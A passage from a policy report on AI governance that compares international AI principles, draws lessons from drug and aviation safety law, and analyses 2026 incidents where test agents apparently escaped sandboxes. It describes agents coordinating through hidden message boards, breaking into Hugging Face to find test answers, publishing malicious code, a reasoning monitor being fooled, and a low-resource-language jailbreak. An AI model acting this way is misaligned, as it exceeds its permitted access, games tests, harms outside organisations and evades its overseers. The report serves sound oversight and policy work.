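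| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | None; it is an appeal to governments | A global framework for managing AI risks | One year | Independent oversight, not yet designed |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | None yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial use | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Independent checks, not yet designed |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | Unclear; companies took part in the drafting | Human control and accountability, safety by design, fair sharing of benefits | None | None |

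The two entries with dates are plans to write something, and none of the existing texts has a deadline. Institutions can add deadlines later, as the White House did with the Joint Commitment. In early December, its AI task force and the developers agreed that companies would set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines.

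In September 2025, over 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left before that deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

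### What international documents have in common

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) studied how international bodies describe good AI, using 13 documents published between 2018 and August 2025. Eight came from the EU and one each from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20, the UN, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The EU's AI Act was the only regulation among them.

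A legal researcher read six of the documents and labelled 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team then ran all 13 documents through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings and lists the words typical of each group. Two researchers named each group, or topic. The EU documents produced 100 topics and the others 58, with 26 in common. The team combined both sets of results into 157 concepts and ten themes, and sorted the themes by who was expected to deal with them: single organisations, sectors and national governments, or international bodies.

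All the institutions considered trustworthy AI achievable and wanted many groups involved in governing it, but they disagreed about how far companies should regulate themselves. They also used the same words for different things, so two governments can both endorse "human-centric" AI without agreeing on much. Over time the EU's documents moved from ethical principles to compliance and enforcement, and the word "accountability" became less common. The institutions said little about the environment, especially in recent EU texts. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend turning principles into technical standards and measurements, and writing shared definitions that computers can read.

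The study is a good guide to what officials wrote, but it cannot show whether a document changed what any company did. Eight of the 13 documents are from the EU, so the overall picture partly reflects the EU's approach. The collection also leaves out the summit declarations and the Seoul commitments, which deal most directly with frontier models.

### Cover for companies, or groundwork for law?

Critics argue that these forums make companies look responsible without requiring much of them. A developer can gain respectability by attending a reception at Buckingham Palace, even if it has promised nothing that anyone could check. Talks can also become a reason to delay legislation. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI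 regulation*, 2026). If the Manchester Compact takes until late 2027 and ends in vague language, Britain will have delayed legislation for a year and gained very little.

Summits are also criticised for whom they invite. Before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, protested in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The four civil society signatories on Canada's list for the Paris Call are all research and policy organisations, with no unions or consumer groups. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" at the Dumfries talks, but the talks were confidential, so the public cannot find out which proposals the companies resisted. Even an open meeting may not be enough. Child rights groups used the Geneva dialogue to urge governments to go beyond commitments and put safeguards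 and accountability in place (World Vision, *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, 2026).

Defenders of the forums can point to some concrete results. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, so European law is partly based on a non-binding text. The Council of Europe's convention on AI will become legally binding if enough countries ratify it, though Golpayegani and colleagues found that none had done so by March 2026. The Bletchley and Seoul summits led governments to set up testing institutes and a network to connect them. Confidential talks can also be useful, because rivals may admit to problems in private that they would deny in public.

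The charge that forums give cover is strongest when a forum replaces firmer measures. The Seoul summit did not, since lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels went on to write rules. Burnham's choice to put the Compact before a bill is more worrying. Britain could avoid the problem by drafting the bill while it negotiates the Compact.

The complaint about exclusion is harder to answer, because the most inclusive forum, the UN, has little power over developers, and the small meetings that developers attend leave most people out. Excluding people is unfair to them and can also make models less safe. At the UN dialogue, the EU warned that AI trained mainly on a few languages serves speakers of other languages worse. Safeguards have also worked less well in those other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into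 languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages, although it refused almost all of them in English. Later models may do better, but testing only in English would not show whether they do.

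## How can safety be built in before an incident forces it?

Many safety laws follow a disaster. Before one happens, companies can say what a new rule would cost them, but nobody can name the people it would save. Afterwards, the victims can be identified and the rule is harder to oppose. AI developers and governments got a milder warning in 2026, when models broke into real computer systems during tests, apparently without injuring anyone.

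### Two drug disasters

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. A year later Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Companies could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a set period.

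That law largely protected Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in many countries took for morning sickness from the late 1950s. Mothers who had taken it gave birth to more than 10,000 babies with severe defects, such as missing limbs. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, kept asking the American company for better evidence until doctors abroad discovered the harm in 1961.

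Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices, but his bill was in trouble. Newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October a version of the bill was law. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The scandal got the bill passed, but much of its text came from reforms that Kefauver's committee had already prepared.

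### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why acting early is hard. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee which of its effects will matter. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, engineers built older encryption methods into so many systems that replacing them takes years, even after a warning.

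Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct, so that mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

### How models got out of their tests

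Testers measure how well a model can hack by asking it to break into a simulated target, usually with its normal safeguards off. They run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated. In 2026, models from four developers escaped and entered real systems.

| Developer | What the models entered | How they reached the internet | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
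| OpenAI | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | They exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic | Several organisations, in four incidents | A contractor's sandbox was connected by mistake | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed three incidents on 30 July |
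| Meta | One organisation | A contractor's sandbox was connected by mistake | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | A contractor's test was apparently set up wrongly | The *Wall Street Journal* reported it in September and Google confirmed it |

OpenAI had the most warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on an internal service. Late that month, a team noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked the service out. Engineers repaired it and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling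 the problem did not know about the messages.

The agents soon set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some refused, and one called it "clearly unethical". Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were involved. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

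*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because it had told the models they had no internet access. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Its usual pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

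Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same security contractor, Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models apparently took no information from the systems they entered.

### Which duties applied

An official of California's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law does not require companies to report most escapes that injure nobody. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government therefore knows how many other escapes companies have not disclosed.

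In Europe, the AI Office's enforcement powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web. OpenAI can argue that the reporting duty did not cover the model that did most of the damage, because it never released that model. That argument is weaker for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. OpenAI did report a separate May incident in which its agents took over a German wiki. Outside researchers discovered that incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

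### What changed afterwards

The companies acted first. OpenAI interrupted some training, put its largest planned run on hold and tightened its monitoring. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and wrote new rules for the contractors that run them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

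In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, bringing back parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed SB 813, the bill on outside assessors that had not become law in 2025 (Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). In November his office announced next steps towards compulsory safety standards (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). As in 1962, the incident revived proposals that legislators had already drafted.

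SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the OpenAI break-in. That is plausible, but it might still not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, so an auditor might have approved it too. An auditor would have been more likely to notice that the company was not running its monitors on its most dangerous tests.

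Collingridge's dilemma explains only part of what went wrong. Anthropic's tests did not cover the particular mixture of real and simulated clues that its models met. But researchers had warned for years that models might escape their tests, and OpenAI's staff saw it happening in May. Changing course was also still easy, since the repairs took only weeks. The companies knew enough to take precautions before the break-ins, but they took them only afterwards. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) drew the same lesson for Congress in a letter to Meta: "We cannot wait for a more consequential incident".

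### Thresholds fixed in advance

Before anyone has a financial stake in the answer, a company or regulator can set a threshold for what result would require stronger safeguards or a halt. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result when a launch is close. The threshold fails if it is vague, if nobody independent measures the result, or if the company can change the consequence.

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED. Anthropic's argument has some force, but rivals were already racing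 when it made the promise. A threshold that a company will drop when competition gets harder offers little protection when the public most needs it.

Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Including expected acceleration is sensible because a warning should come early, but it makes the moment of crossing a matter of judgement, and better measurement would not fully settle disputes about it. If the threshold were a doubling of speed, METR's estimates would range from below it to above it. A policy therefore has to specify in advance what happens when the result is uncertain, and the cautious choice is to treat the threshold as crossed until someone shows otherwise.

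OpenAI's record is also mixed. In August it determined that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, and it paused some of the work. This is evidence that a self-set threshold can make a company hold back work. But OpenAI was also rewriting the document that contained the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The document dates mostly from 2023 and probably needed revision. The revision would be more convincing if the old version stayed in force for any model that had already reached one of its thresholds, and if an outsider compared the two versions.

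### A written safety case before release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, so gaps in the evidence count against the operator.

A safety case for an AI test might include the claim "the model cannot reach the internet", followed by the proof. Anthropic and Irregular each believed this about their tests, but neither had checked carefully enough. Anthropic now asks contractors to verify the claim before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it.

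A safety case fails when people write it to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe. AI developers could make a similar mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no catastrophe. A reviewer whose only job is to find flaws in the safety case would help, provided the company has to answer the objections in writing.

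### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood what an air traffic control clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

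NASA's confidential reporting system grew out of this failure. Its staff remove names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were reaching the internet, those developers could have searched their own records two months sooner. OpenAI might also have taken its evidence more seriously if someone had been required to write it up.

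Near-miss reporting would be harder for AI than for aviation. There are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess who sent a report, whereas a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands. Developers also can't report a model's escape if they haven't noticed it. Confidentiality could hide serious failures from the public, so incidents that harm outsiders should lead to a public notice after the victims have secured their systems.

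Existing laws contain parts of such a scheme. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). But yearly summaries will come too late to warn anyone about a flaw that models are already exploiting.

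### Review dates and protected funding

A law can require officials to re-examine it on a set date. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. This addresses Collingridge's dilemma, since lawmakers can act before they know everything and correct the rule later. However, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may be too busy or divided to act on them. An automatic expiry date would force a decision, but opponents could then end the rule by delaying the vote. A safer design keeps the old rule in force until a new one replaces it, and requires an extra review after certain events, such as a model breaking into an outside system.

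Reviewers also need money that doesn't depend on pleasing a minister or a developer. A legislature could charge large developers a fee, using a formula fixed for several years, and put the money into a fund for testing. American drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992, and reviews became faster. But the agency negotiates the programme with the industry every five years, which critics say makes it too attentive to the companies. A fixed formula would avoid some of that bargaining. The legislature could still cut the fund later, though, and a formula based on the number of developers would fail if they merged or left.

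### Someone who can say stop

OpenAI's staff saw the warnings, but different people saw different parts, and those on call in June decided to let the test run. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an engineer who is unsure no longer has to justify an interruption.

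Kelsey had a similar advantage in 1960. The company had to give her adequate evidence that thalidomide was safe, so she didn't have to prove that it was dangerous. A named person with this power also can't assume that somebody else will act.

Someone with the power to stop a test or release may not use it when they should. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives. An employee may also fear that halting a valuable launch would hurt their career. A company could therefore let a named person stop a test or release immediately, require the board to explain in writing if it overrules them, and send that explanation to the regulator. Because the board could still go ahead, the regulator would need its own power to stop a release, with published reasons and a quick appeal.

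### Following one finding through the institutions

Both OpenAI and Anthropic learned that agents are more likely to act outside their permitted limits when they cannot solve a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Other developers need to know this, and sharing it would barely help an attacker. Ideally, the finding would pass through five steps.

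| Step | What should happen | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Research review | The developer's reviewers share the lesson, without the attack methods, as soon as they see it | OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, but the public learned of them only after the break-in |
| Testing | Government and private testers check whether other models do the same | Testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models |
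| Standard | Experts specify isolation, monitoring and a safe way for a model to give up | Anthropic's new rules cover its own contractors; an ISO standard can take three years |
| Rule | A regulator makes developers and their contractors follow the specification | Many legal duties start at release, after the dangerous tests |
| Incident report | Developers report escapes, and reviewers and testers learn whether the rule works | California requires no report of most harmless escapes |

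A review before the work starts, like Stanford's, could require a plan for escapes. Writing a standard doesn't have to be the slowest step. Anthropic published its contractor rules less than six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and a standards body could issue similar rules as a temporary specification while a committee writes the full standard.

The lack of incident reports does more damage, because without them nobody can tell whether the earlier steps are working. Also, no institution is responsible for passing findings from one step to the next. A government testing institute, which already has the technical staff, could do this if the law required it to receive every report of an escape and warn developers within days.

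Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices could matter well beyond the state. If its new standards cover testing before release, other governments will be able to copy them.

### When three checks are really one

How much safety extra checks add depends on whether they fail in different ways. Suppose three checks each miss 20 per cent of 1,000 dangerous cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first check misses 200 cases, the second misses 40 of those, and the third misses 8 of those 40, so 0.8 per cent of cases get past all three. If all three checks miss the same 200 cases, 20 per cent get through.

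Real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all three checks miss the same 100 of the 1,000 cases, and each also misses 100 of the other 900 at random. Each check still misses 20 per cent, but together they miss about 101 cases, or 10 per cent. A fourth check that missed the same 100 would catch at most one or two more. A different kind of check that caught 80 per cent of the remaining cases would leave only about 20.

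When Anthropic tested its safeguards against the summer's incidents, it found that a monitor reading Claude Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the malicious program, because the monitor also wrongly concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. A filter that looked for hacking would have blocked all three of the main incidents. Combining the monitor with the filter therefore gives better protection than using two monitors that both read the model's reasoning.

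Institutions can also share blind spots. An internal team, an outside auditor and a regulator may all approve a model based on the same test results. If the test was faulty, their three approvals add almost no assurance. Three developers used Irregular, which created a similar weakness because a mistake by that one firm could affect all of them. Regulators should ask how many separate sources of evidence support a decision, and require at least one that neither the developer nor its usual contractor produced.

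### Do early rules freeze bad methods?

Newsom gave a reasonable argument against acting too early when he vetoed SB 1047. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. A cheaper model might be just as dangerous, and companies might keep following an outdated rule because it was the law.

Drug regulation also shows that a strict rule can do serious harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. A bad requirement can also last for decades. The FDA did not create a formal route for approving some urgent drugs on earlier evidence until 1992, after years of protests by people with AIDS.

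The danger is greatest when a law specifies a particular benchmark or a fixed amount of computing power. The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and left the details to the FDA, which could revise them as trial methods improved. An AI law could likewise require developers to prove that dangerous tests are isolated, name who can stop them and report any escape. A technical body could then update the methods every few months.

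Waiting to regulate has the same drawback, because companies get used to their own methods when the law doesn't specify any. Anthropic relied on a single layer of defence, and OpenAI left its monitors off some of its most dangerous tests, though no rule required either choice. A badly chosen benchmark could mislead regulators for years, but a duty to notify people when a model has broken into their computers would still be useful after today's tests are obsolete.
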